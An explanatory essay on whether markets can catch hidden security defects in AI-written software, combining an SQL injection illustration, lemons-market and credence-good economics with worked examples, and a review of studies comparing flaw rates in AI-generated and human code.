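# Can Markets Detect Hidden Defects in AI-Written Software Before They Accumulate?

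## What a hidden software defect is, and what a market would have to do to catch it

A hidden (or latent) defect is a flaw already present in a piece of software that neither ordinary use nor the buyer's own checks reveal. Such flaws have always existed, but they matter more now that language models, the AI systems behind coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, write code in bulk. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft each disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. AI-written code here means code that a language model produced wholly or mostly, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Buyers of other goods that they cannot inspect, such as medicines or used cars, rely on reputation, independent testers, insurers and courts to keep sellers careful. Whether the same forces work on AI-written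 code depends on how software flaws come to light and who pays for them.

### A flaw that passes every demonstration

One change that Liu and colleagues traced was in data-formulator, a public Microsoft project. GitHub Copilot had added a feature that pasted a user-supplied table name directly into a database command. Such a command works correctly when the table name is ordinary. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

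MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public list of software weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a website lets a user called wiley search for items that he owns. The program takes whatever he types, puts quote marks around it, and adds it to a command asking for items whose owner is wiley and whose name is the typed word. If he types *lamp*, he gets his lamp. If he types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the quote mark after *name* closes the item name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition it now checks is:

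`owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

Databases evaluate AND before OR, and *a* always equals *a*, so the condition holds for every row in the table and Wiley sees everybody's items. On some database servers, a slightly different input deletes them. The attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the standard language for database commands. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the text can never act as a command. The safe version takes hardly any longer to write than the unsafe one.

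A buyer watching a demonstration sees the software work. So do the buyer's staff, every working day, as long as nobody types a hostile string. The closest thing to a warning might be an error message when the apostrophe in a customer's name, such as O'Reilly, breaks the command. The buyer would probably report that as a bug with surnames. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* analyses cases like this, where one programming mistake causes both ordinary failures and security failures and users find it too costly to tell them apart.

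Developers of AI models have had a similar blind spot. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) observed that the standard tests for coding models often measured whether the code worked but not whether it was secure, and warned that this could make security a lower priority in training.

### Defects, vulnerabilities and the tools that look for them

American government-contract law has had to distinguish latent (hidden) defects from patent (open) ones, because a buyer who accepts goods keeps some rights over latent defects that it loses over patent ones. In a 1973 case that the law firm Cohen Seglias cites, a contract appeals board held a defect to be patent because the buyer could have found it "without undue effort". A defect is also not latent if the buyer knew of it when accepting the goods, however hard it was to find. Under this test, whether a defect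 is hidden depends on how much effort the buyer would need to find it, as well as on the flaw itself. A bank with a security team and access to the source code might spot the pasted table name in minutes, while a dental practice running the same program never would.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use. Some defects become vulnerabilities only when the code around them changes. In a project called hysteria2, for example, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that would let an attacker add other commands if outside input ever reached it. Liu and colleagues judged that the code was not necessarily exploitable as it stood. It would have become exploitable if a later programmer had connected it to a text box, possibly without knowing of the danger.

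When someone discloses a vulnerability, the people who run a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) can give it a number. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, whereas MITRE's weakness list describes types of flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a running list of catalogued flaws that the laboratory has traced to AI-written code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* quotes a researcher at the laboratory as saying that nobody had tracked such flaws before. One entry is CVE-2026-33890, a high-severity flaw in a program called MyTube that let someone gain administrator rights without logging in. A flaw gets a CVE number only after somebody finds and reports it, so the catalogue records only defects that are no longer hidden.

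The most common way to look for the rest is static analysis, which automatically scans code for known bad patterns without running it and raises an alert for each one it finds. Scanners both raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Liu and colleagues checked 99 alerts by hand and found that roughly one in seven was a false alarm. Missed flaws are the more serious problem for a buyer. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a logic solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a set of conditions, to prove that particular flaws in AI-written code were exploitable. Six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of these proven vulnerabilities. The result comes from one collection of programs, and scanners do better on patterns they have rules for, but it still makes a clean scan weak evidence that code is safe.

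SQL injection is a famous flaw but far from the most common. Of the 22,687 security alerts that Liu and colleagues attributed to AI-written changes, only 591 concerned raw queries sent through SQLAlchemy, a widely used Python database library. Path traversal, in which a user supplies a file name that points outside the intended folder, accounted for 8,677.

### Who pays for which kind of flaw

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save effort now and require more later. Liu and colleagues count three different things as technical debt, and the differences matter for a market because different people bear the consequences.

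Close to nine in ten alerts are "code smells", or maintainability problems. The program works, but the next programmer will struggle with it. For example, when Claude Code changed ArchiveBox, a popular public project, the new code caught and silently discarded every possible error while loading certain data, so a later fault would leave no trace. Whoever maintains the code pays for such problems, and the cost can be large. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites the common estimate that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development. With commercial software, the maintainer is normally the seller, which gives the seller its own reason to care, though it may pass some of the burden on to buyers through higher prices or slower updates.

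Errors make the program do the wrong thing or stop. In Firecrawl, another public project, the AI agent Devin wrote a line that used an undefined variable, and the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. An error like this harms users, but they notice it and know whose product failed.

Security holes are especially hard for a market to catch because they often harm people who never bought the software. MITRE describes a wave of attacks in 2008 in which a single injection string worked against many different programs, and the attackers then used the compromised websites to serve malicious code. Visitors to those sites had no say in what software the sites ran and could not put pressure on its maker by refusing to buy it.

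### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists commonly sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

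Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, name software as a prime example of a credence good, alongside medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. They note that economists use the term in two senses. In the sense they adopt, the buyer can tell that the problem is gone but not whether the remedy was the right one. For example, a car owner knows that the repaired car runs but never learns whether it needed a new engine. Other writers mean goods whose quality is expensive to check even after purchase, such as tuna sold as dolphin-safe. The security of a finished program fits this second sense. Security advice is closer to the first, and *Information Security as a Credence Good* (2013) examines firms that manage other companies' security and may misrepresent the risks they diagnose.

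A single program has qualities of all three classes. Its features are search qualities, which a buyer can check in a demonstration or a free trial. Its reliability is mostly an experience quality, since crashes and wrong results turn up in use, although an error that needs a rare combination of circumstances may take years to appear. Its security is mostly a credence quality. Buyers do learn something from a break-in, but they learn it late, and the evidence is imprecise because determined attackers also get into good software and bad software may never be attacked.

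*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, so that the owner can check that he really changed it. The nearest equivalent in software is the source code, but most buyers could not read it, and many sellers do not hand it over. When sellers withhold it, outside researchers have to reconstruct the code from the finished product before they can test it (Kemper, *When the Vibes Are Off*, 2025).

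### Four routes from the model to the user

AI-written code can reach a user inside a vendor's product. This is the case where a market is best placed to catch hidden defects, because a named seller charges a price and can lose future sales.

A hidden defect can also arrive in an open-source library, which anyone may read and use for free and which vendors build into their own products. The Georgia Tech list includes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that could let an attacker with physical access to a device compromise its secret keys. The device's owner has probably never heard of wolfSSL. Public code is not guaranteed to be inspected. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, and AI-introduced defects that lasted longer where human review was shallow. A volunteer maintainer has some reputation at stake but no revenue, so any financial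 penalty has to fall on the companies that build the library into something they sell.

A third possibility is an app whose maker cannot program. Kemper describes "vibe coding", in which a person builds software entirely by instructing AI agents and does not review the code. Economic accounts of hidden quality, such as the lemons model in which bad products drive out good ones, usually assume that the seller knows something the buyer does not. A vibe coder may know no more than the customer. Grigg (2008) argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that this is true of security in general, and that neither buyers nor sellers know enough to make a rational decision.

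Finally, when a firm has AI write software for its own use, there is no outside seller to punish. Klotz notes that the firm bears the full consequences when such software fails, including any legal liability, because the vendors of AI coding tools expressly disclaim responsibility for what the tools generate. Since the firm is both maker and buyer, it has no motive to cheat, but it may still not know about the defects. Its customers, whose data the software may hold, are as exposed as they would be if the firm had bought the software.

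On all of these routes, users seldom know whether AI wrote the code, and even experts can get it wrong. In June 2026 the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in the data company Snowflake's public code and blamed an AI tool that the project's records listed as a co-author. Journalists who read the code changes found that the AI had contributed to a different file, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026).

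### What would have to happen

For a market to expose and punish hidden flaws before they pile up, four things must all be true:

1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. Buyers learn of it.
3. The seller loses more than prevention would have cost.
4. All this happens faster than new flaws arrive.

Someone who finds the flaw has to report it. An attacker has a strong reason to keep it secret. A seller may fix it without telling anyone, which protects customers who install the update but gives them no reason to think less of the seller. News of a flaw also helps buyers only if they can tell that it affects a product they use, and the owner of a device containing wolfSSL may be unable to tell.

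The penalty can be lost customers, a lower share price, higher insurance premiums or damages in court. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) isolates the simplest of these, lost customers, by assuming that no court will enforce a promise and that customers can respond to a broken one only by no longer buying. This penalty doesn't work if customers never learn that the seller broke the promise. Kemper sees liability and customer demand as the two forces that might discourage careless AI coding, but concedes that neither has done much for software security so far.

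The first three conditions multiply together. If *f* is the chance that someone finds and reports a flaw, *d* the chance that buyers then learn of it, *L* the seller's loss when they do, and *C* the cost of having prevented it, a seller who cares only about money will prevent the flaw when

*f* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that prevention costs $1,000 per flaw, that outsiders report one flaw in ten, and that buyers hear about half of those. Each publicised flaw must then cost the seller more than $20,000 for prevention to be worthwhile. *C* is also larger than the easy repair of an SQL injection suggests, because a seller does not know in advance which line is flawed and has to pay for checking all of them.

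The fourth condition concerns the stock of flaws, and a market could meet the other three and still fail it. If *n* new flaws arrive each month and people remove a constant share *r* of the existing ones, the stock settles at *n*/*r*. With 100 new flaws a month and 10% removed, that is 1,000. If the output of code triples and inspection doesn't improve, the stock settles at 3,000. If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flaws a month and more than that arrive, the stock keeps growing. AI directly affects *n*. Anthropic published a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) in which its Claude model made 3,957 changes and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Liu and colleagues think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code that arrives at such a rate.

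## When buyers cannot judge quality: what economic theory predicts

A seller deciding whether to prevent a flaw has to consider competitors as well as the chance of exposure. If buyers cannot see the difference, a rival who skips the checking can charge the same price at a lower cost. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this affects careful sellers, using second-hand cars as his example. Economists now use "lemons market", from the American slang for a bad car, for any market where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not.

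### Why careful sellers leave

Suppose a sound program is worth 120 to a buyer and costs 90 to make, while a flawed one is worth 50 and costs 40. The sound program creates a gain of 30 and the flawed one only 10. If buyers could tell them apart, each kind would sell at its own price and careful sellers would do well.

Since buyers cannot tell, they offer one price for everything. Say they know roughly what share *q* of the programs on sale is sound, and compete with one another until the price equals the average value:

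50(1 − *q*) + 120*q* = 50 + 70*q*.

When 80% of programs are sound, the price is 106, so a careful seller earns 16 and a careless one earns 66. When half are sound, the price is 85, which is less than the 90 it costs to make a sound program. Careful sellers break even when 50 + 70*q* equals 90, at *q* = 4/7, or about 57%. Below that share they leave, which lowers *q* further, until the price falls to 50 and only flawed programs are worth selling.

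The outcome is even worse in Akerlof's own example, where no car sells at any price. Car quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p* for it. This total collapse requires many grades of quality, with each grade driving out the one above it. With only two grades, the bad one still sells, which describes software better.

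Software also differs from used cars because its maker chooses how carefully to build it, whereas a car owner sells whatever car he has. At *q* = 80% a careful seller still makes money, but it would make 50 more by skipping the checks, because one firm's decision barely changes average quality. Akerlof noted that the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who provides it. A market of software makers can therefore deteriorate from any starting point unless something penalises individual careless sellers. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that help. A brand name, for instance, lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future.

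### What cheap code and cheap review do to the numbers

The gap of 50 between the two costs is the price of checking. AI affects both the writing and the checking, with different results.

In a hypothetical market with 70 sound programs and 30 flawed ones, the price is 99 and careful sellers earn 9 on each program. If cheap code generation adds 30 more flawed programs, the sound share drops to 54% and the price falls below 88. Careful sellers then leave because the price no longer covers their cost of 90. This happens once the market has 53 flawed programs.

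But careful sellers can use AI too. If it cuts the cost of writing from 40 to 10 for everyone, a sound program costs 60 to make, and careful sellers can stay in business until the sound share falls below one in seven. So cheaper code may not drive them out. Skipping the checks still saves 50, however, so sellers are as tempted to cut corners as before. Checking also grows from just over half of a careful seller's costs to five-sixths, which makes it the obvious place to save money.

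Cheaper review reduces the temptation to skip it. If AI cuts the cost of checking from 50 to 20, a careless seller saves only 20. Buyers can also run an AI reviewer. Suppose half the programs in a market are sound, too few for careful sellers to survive, and buyers have a tool that never flags a sound program and catches a quarter of the flawed ones. Among the programs that pass, the sound share rises to 4/7, just enough to bring careful sellers back.

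Keeping sellers careful requires a much better tool. Suppose that every seller is careful and the price is 120. A seller who skips the checks saves 50, but if the tool catches the flawed program, the seller has to sell it at 50 and loses 70. Skipping the checks is profitable unless the tool catches at least 50/70, or 71%, of flawed programs. If the checks cost 20, a catch rate of 29% is enough. The scanners in *Broken by Default* missed nearly all of the proven vulnerabilities, so they would fall far short of either figure.

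### Anderson's three causes

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied the lemons argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to explain a common complaint among security engineers, that bad products drive out good ones even where vendors compete. He offered no data on software prices, and his argument for lemons rests on Akerlof's model. His best evidence is about a different question, who bears the loss. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party who could protect a system does not suffer when it fails.

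Anderson also named two causes that would remain even if buyers could see every flaw, one of which is the race to market. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, the first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, and switching is expensive for customers. These features favour a few dominant firms, so releasing a product early can be worth more than making it secure. Anderson regarded the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in such markets.

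The other is the pull of the dominant platform. The maker of an operating system has to attract developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson thought this explained why Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support, and why most applications on Windows NT could bypass its access controls. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argued that once a vendor has captured its market, it does the reverse and adds too much security, to lock its customers in.

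These two causes limit what better information can do. In the worked example, suppose a flawed program gains 80 in value because all the buyer's suppliers and staff already use it. It is then worth 130, and a fully informed buyer will choose it over a sound program worth 120. Job security can also influence the choice. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong.

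### Do sellers know any better?

In Akerlof's model, people selling used cars know the quality of their cars. Grigg objects that a buyer's inability to judge quality doesn't show that the seller can judge it. Grigg gives the example of a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not that it stops burglars. Hiring a burglar to test it would prove little, because the next one will look for a different gap. The alarm's maker can hardly judge any better whether it works.

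Grigg sorts markets by who has the information. If both sides have it, the market is ordinary. If only the seller has it, the market is a lemons market. If only the buyer has it, the market resembles insurance, where customers may know their own risks better than the insurer does. Grigg places security in the remaining category, where neither side has the information, and calls it a market for silver bullets. He expects firms in such a market to copy one another, because a firm that buys something unusual gets the blame after a break-in, while a firm that followed "best practices" can point out that everyone else did the same. These practices can last a long time whether or not they work.

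His evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a later post on the Financial Cryptography blog, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he acknowledged that he would need more than anecdotes to show that sellers are uninformed. He suggested asking buyers and sellers similar questions and checking whether suppliers' claims are related to the rate of incidents. The post also cites a survey that Microsoft and RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey is good evidence about buyers but not about sellers.

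Anderson, whose view Grigg was disputing, provides some support for Grigg's argument. Anderson and Moore describe software as a market for lemons, but add that in many cases "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper shows why this could be true of a diligent vendor. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson gives 100,000, but his own inputs imply a tenth of that). The defender has about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug, and has not found 99% of the bugs in the product. The true position is probably better for the defender, because some real bugs are easier to find than others and, as Anderson allows, a single repair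 may remove many at once.

### The same numbers when nobody knows

Suppose instead that no seller can tell whether its own program is sound, and that each learns its costs only after agreeing a price. With the figures from the worked example, if half the programs are sound, buyers pay 85 and the average cost is 65, so every seller expects to earn 20. No seller withdraws, because none knows that its program is worth more than 85. In general, the expected profit is 10 + 20*q*, which is positive for every value of *q*. Akerlof made the same point about cars. If buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality, trade goes ahead and its gains return.

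If one seller makes sure its program is sound, its expected cost rises from 65 to 90 and the program's expected value rises from 85 to 120, a net gain of 10. Because buyers cannot see the extra work, the price stays at 85, and the seller's profit of 20 becomes a loss of 5. A seller who deliberately does cheap work earns 45.

When neither buyers nor sellers can judge quality, this does not drive good sellers out, but it gives no seller a reason to become good, so the share of sound software is still likely to fall over time. The case where sellers do know their quality differs more in its remedies, since those sellers can disclose it or back it with a warranty. Sellers who don't know it have nothing to disclose until somebody pays to find out.

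### The seller who has not read the code

If a company sells AI-written code that none of its staff has read, it does not know that a particular line pastes a user's text into a database command. Grigg's description fits that flaw. But the company does know that nobody read the code, and its customers do not, which is enough to bring back Akerlof's problem.

Suppose that nine in ten properly reviewed programs are sound, but only one in ten unreviewed programs is. With the earlier values, a reviewed program is worth 113 on average and an unreviewed one 57. If they cost 90 and 40 to produce, as before, careful sellers leave once fewer than 59% of sellers review their code, compared with 57% in the original example. A lemons market can therefore develop even when sellers know only how carefully they reviewed their code, not whether it has defects.

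An established vendor usually knows this, but a vibe coder may know that no review took place and have no idea how much that matters. If customers realise that they are buying from an amateur, they can pay 57 and nobody has misled them. A customer who obtains the code and runs a good AI reviewer over it may even know more than the seller, as in Grigg's insurance market.

Grigg's argument depends on security knowledge being too expensive for either buyers or sellers to obtain. As AI lowers the price of a competent review, more of the sellers who don't know whether their software is secure will have chosen not to find out.

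### When credence-good markets work

In Akerlof's model the seller offers a finished product. Custom software and security work are closer to car repair, because the seller also decides what the customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer ask when such an expert will act honestly without supervision. In their model a customer has either a minor or a major problem and can't tell which. The expert diagnoses the problem, provides a cheap or an expensive treatment, and charges for one of the two. The expert might do too little, do more than necessary, or charge for work not done.

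Suppose a clinic orders a booking system. A basic version costs the developer 40 and a hardened one 90. There is a 40% chance that attackers would break the basic version, in which case the clinic needs the hardened one, and only the developer can judge this. A system that meets the clinic's needs is worth 120 to it, and one that fails is worth nothing. Several developers compete, and each can diagnose what the clinic needs for free.

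The two conditions that matter most are liability and verifiability. In this model, liability means a developer cannot supply the basic version to a clinic that needs the hardened one. Verifiability means the clinic can find out, and prove, which version it received.

| Condition that holds | Price | What clinics receive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 for everyone | The basic version, whatever they need |
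| Liability only | 60 for everyone | The version they need |
| Verifiability only | 40 for basic, 90 for hardened | The version they need |

With neither liability nor verifiability, four clinics in ten get a system that fails, and the average clinic is 28 worse off than it would be with honest service. If more than two-thirds of clinics needed the hardened version, clinics would stop buying altogether. With liability alone, a flat price solves the problem. The developer cannot get away with doing too little and is paid no more for doing too much. With verifiability alone, equal profit margins solve it. A developer who makes the same profit on both versions has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and clinics can use the prices to avoid a developer whose margins favour one version.

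Honest service in the model also depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers are alike, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is never strictly true. The second is that a customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis, which often holds for software because changing supplier is expensive. If a second opinion cost less than 30 in the clinic example, liability alone would still produce sound systems, but developers would specialise and some clinics would pay for two diagnoses. Cheap AI diagnosis may push the software market in that direction.

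Verifiability is only partly available in software. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who asks to see the replaced car part must still know that it came from his car and be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter. Similarly, a clinic that receives a security-review report must know that the report covers the version it is running and that the review was done well. A bank with its own engineers and access to the source code could check both. Language models probably make the problem worse for other buyers, since they can write a convincing report as easily as they write code.

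Liability is even harder to apply. Even for ordinary repairs, Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that strict liability is practical, because a badly repaired item may work for some time before it fails. A longer liability period would catch more bad repairs, but it would also cover breakdowns the repairer did not cause, and a fully insured customer has less reason to look after the item. Software has all of these problems. A security hole may sit unnoticed for years, the attacker may get in through the customer's own weak password, and a customer who expects full compensation may not bother to install updates. The model also assumes that customers always find out when they received too little, but a company may never learn that someone copied its data.

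In theory, either liability or verifiability is sufficient on its own. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 936 participants who traded as buyers and sellers under 16 combinations of rules. Liability had a large effect on market efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor one. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently delivered too little. This is discouraging for software, because liability is the condition it meets least well. Buyers could tell from their own payoffs when a seller had given them too little, so reputation had a better chance of working in the laboratory than it has with hidden defects.

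### An experiment with AI systems as the lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the buyers' side of Akerlof's model with AI systems as the product. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", 15%. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

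The researchers varied the number of lemons in the pool (three, six or nine out of ten) and how much participants could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A seventh group, facing nine lemons, saw a second indicator, data quality, that identified the good system with certainty.

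The partial label should matter most in the middle case, where six in ten systems are lemons. A buyer who picks a system blindly earns 13.5 coins on average, compared with 16.5 for working alone. Choosing among systems with a high label raises the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67% and average earnings to 19.5 coins.

Participants without labels adjusted too little to the number of lemons. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds. The accuracy label did not change how often participants used AI, but it helped them pick better systems. It raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions with three lemons and 24 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which was not statistically significant. Even participants who could identify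 the good system with certainty handed over only 58% of their decisions to AI.

The most relevant result for Akerlof's argument is that people kept using AI when most of it was bad. In his model, buyers judge average quality correctly, and careful sellers leave as offers fall. Suppose instead, in the software example, that only 10% of programs are sound but buyers believe 60% are. Buyers then pay 92, so careful sellers stay and earn 2, careless sellers earn 52, and the average buyer gets a program worth 57, a loss of 35. Such optimism would delay the collapse Akerlof described.

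How far this carries over to code is uncertain. Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and had no live sellers, so their experiment could not test whether careful sellers would leave the market or careless ones would disguise their products. Participants also learned after every decision whether the answer was correct. A company that buys software with a hidden defect gets no such feedback, so its estimates would probably be worse.

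The label in the experiment was also free, honest and fairly informative. Existing code scanners are much less informative. The scanners in *Broken by Default* missed 97.8% of individual flaws. If a scanner passed the same share of flawed programs, a clean result in the six-lemon market would raise the chance of getting a good product from 40% to about 40.5%.

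## Counting the flaws: is AI-written code worse than human-written code?

The worked examples of lemons markets assumed a share of flawed programs. Published counts of flaws disagree on whether AI is raising that share. Researchers who ask a model for code and scan its output usually find more security flaws than in human code, at least in Python and Java. The most carefully matched study of AI-written code in real projects found about as many serious alerts per line as in human code, and fewer alerts overall. The counts differ partly because the code differs and partly because researchers count flaws in different ways.

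### One set of functions, several answers

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, started with about 507,000 Python and Java functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written for public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared these with versions that three AI models wrote from the description that came with each function. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added functions in C, an older language common in operating systems and devices, bringing the total to 787,562. Both studies used a scanner called Semgrep to look for security flaws.

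In Python, Semgrep flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 8.0% of ChatGPT's. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions, 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 19.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's. In C, the answer depends on whether flaws are counted per function or per line. The table compares people with gpt-oss, the OpenAI model that Improta and colleagues used for C. The per-line figures are their totals divided by the average function length, 26.4 lines for people and 14.5 for the model.

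| Semgrep findings in C | People | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one finding | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Findings per 1,000 functions | 207 | 172 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The human-written code had more flaws per function, but the model's code had about 50% more flaws per line. Neither unit is clearly right. Improta and colleagues think the model's functions are shorter largely because they leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks, so counting per function compares more complete code with less complete code. Counting per line makes short code look worse even when it does the same job. A buyer would want to know the number of flaws per job done, which neither count provides.

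The choice of scanner can also reverse the result. The PMD scanner, which looks for general programming faults, raised 202,129 alerts on the human-written Java functions and 161,056 on ChatGPT's. On the same functions, Semgrep found 11,677 security weaknesses in the human code and 29,807 in ChatGPT's.

A single rule can reverse the comparison. Pylint, which looks for general faults in Python, raised about 118 alerts per thousand lines of human code and 95 per thousand lines of ChatGPT's. Nearly half of the human alerts came from one rule, which flags code that uses parts of another component that its programmer has marked as internal. Programmers on large projects often do this on purpose. Without that rule, the human code has about 62 alerts per thousand lines and ChatGPT's has about 92, so ChatGPT's code looks worse.

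A model can also look safe because scanners can't read some of its code. In C, about 16% of the outputs from the model Qwen2.5-Coder were empty or too malformed for the tools to parse, so they raised no security alerts. Qwen had the fewest security findings of any author in C, which Improta and colleagues attribute partly to these failures.

### Who wrote it, and whom to compare it with

Improta and colleagues know which functions are AI-written because a model generated each one for the comparison. Researchers studying ordinary projects can't be certain, so they rely on comments in which developers credit an AI tool, or on traces that the tools leave in a project's change records. Both methods miss AI-written code that has neither, and that code can be counted as human-written.

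Comparisons can give the wrong answer when developers don't label all their AI-written code. Suppose a project contains equal amounts of human code with 12 flaws per thousand lines, labelled AI code with 10, and unlabelled AI code with 20. The AI code averages 15 flaws per thousand lines, so it is worse than the human code. But a researcher who compares the labelled code with everything else would find 10 against 16 and conclude that AI code is safer.

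Flaw rates also depend on the kind of program. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found flaws in 16% of the Python files that developers credited to ChatGPT, but only 2.5% of the TypeScript files. If people use AI for different languages or tasks than they code by hand, a raw comparison of AI-written and human-written code mostly measures those differences. A useful comparison therefore needs human-written code of the same kind, ideally from the same project.

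### Laboratory tests

Pearce and colleagues set the pattern for laboratory tests in 2021, when they gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its output, as Cotroneo and colleagues recount. People still cite that figure, but it comes from a version of Copilot that is now several generations old.

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and repair tools, runs the best-known test of current models. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models tested over four rounds. A year earlier, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) had reported flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. Veracode says models became much better at programming in that year, and nearly all the code they wrote for the test compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program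 it can run. But a program that compiles can still give wrong answers, so the test does not show how much the gap between correctness and security has grown.

The 56% is the models' pass rate on tasks in which security matters, not the share of all AI-written code that is safe. Most code that a company writes doesn't involve the security choices these tasks test. Veracode also gives the models no instruction to write secure code, and tests them without the scanning tools or human reviewers that a software company might add. The release gives no pass rate for human programmers on the same tasks, so the test cannot show that AI writes less secure code than people.

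The result also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Models passed 63% of the time in Python and 30% in Java. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of only 15% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page that other people open. If a quarter of the tasks involved that flaw, the pass rate on the rest would be about 70%.

Finally, the average gives every model equal weight, although developers use some more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the July 2026 ranking at 68%, while six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for those that do not. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 topped the ranking by late October, but that progress remained slow. The code that developers ship may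 therefore have improved somewhat even if the average is flat, provided they have moved to the better models.

There is reason for caution about the emphasis in Veracode's release, because the company gains when businesses worry about AI-written code and the release recommends its own products as part of the remedy. But the university researchers, who have no such product to sell, also found more security flaws in raw model output in two of three languages.

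The models in the university comparison are old. ChatGPT's Python and Java functions came from the version that OpenAI offered in April 2023, so Improta and colleagues gave 600 of their task descriptions to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Claude's Python and Java functions were nearly as long as the human ones, so it matters much less whether faults are counted per function or per line. General faults were also about as common in Claude's code as in people's. Over the 600 tasks, Claude's code had 933 and the human code had 947.

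The security results were different, with Semgrep flagging 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. Most of the gap was in Python, where it flagged 28.0% of Claude's functions and 15.5% of the human ones. High-severity findings appeared in 7.5% of Claude's Python functions and 1.5% of the human ones. The difference was borderline statistically significant in C and not significant in Java.

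These rates come from deliberately hard tasks. The researchers chose descriptions on which at least two of the older models had produced several faults of the same type, and a task that earlier models got wrong is likely to be hard for a new one. Claude made a mistake of the expected type on 63% of the chosen tasks. The selection did not depend on how often people made mistakes, so it probably biases the comparison against AI. The gap in Python still seems too large to dismiss, but its size on ordinary tasks is unknown.

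### Code in real projects

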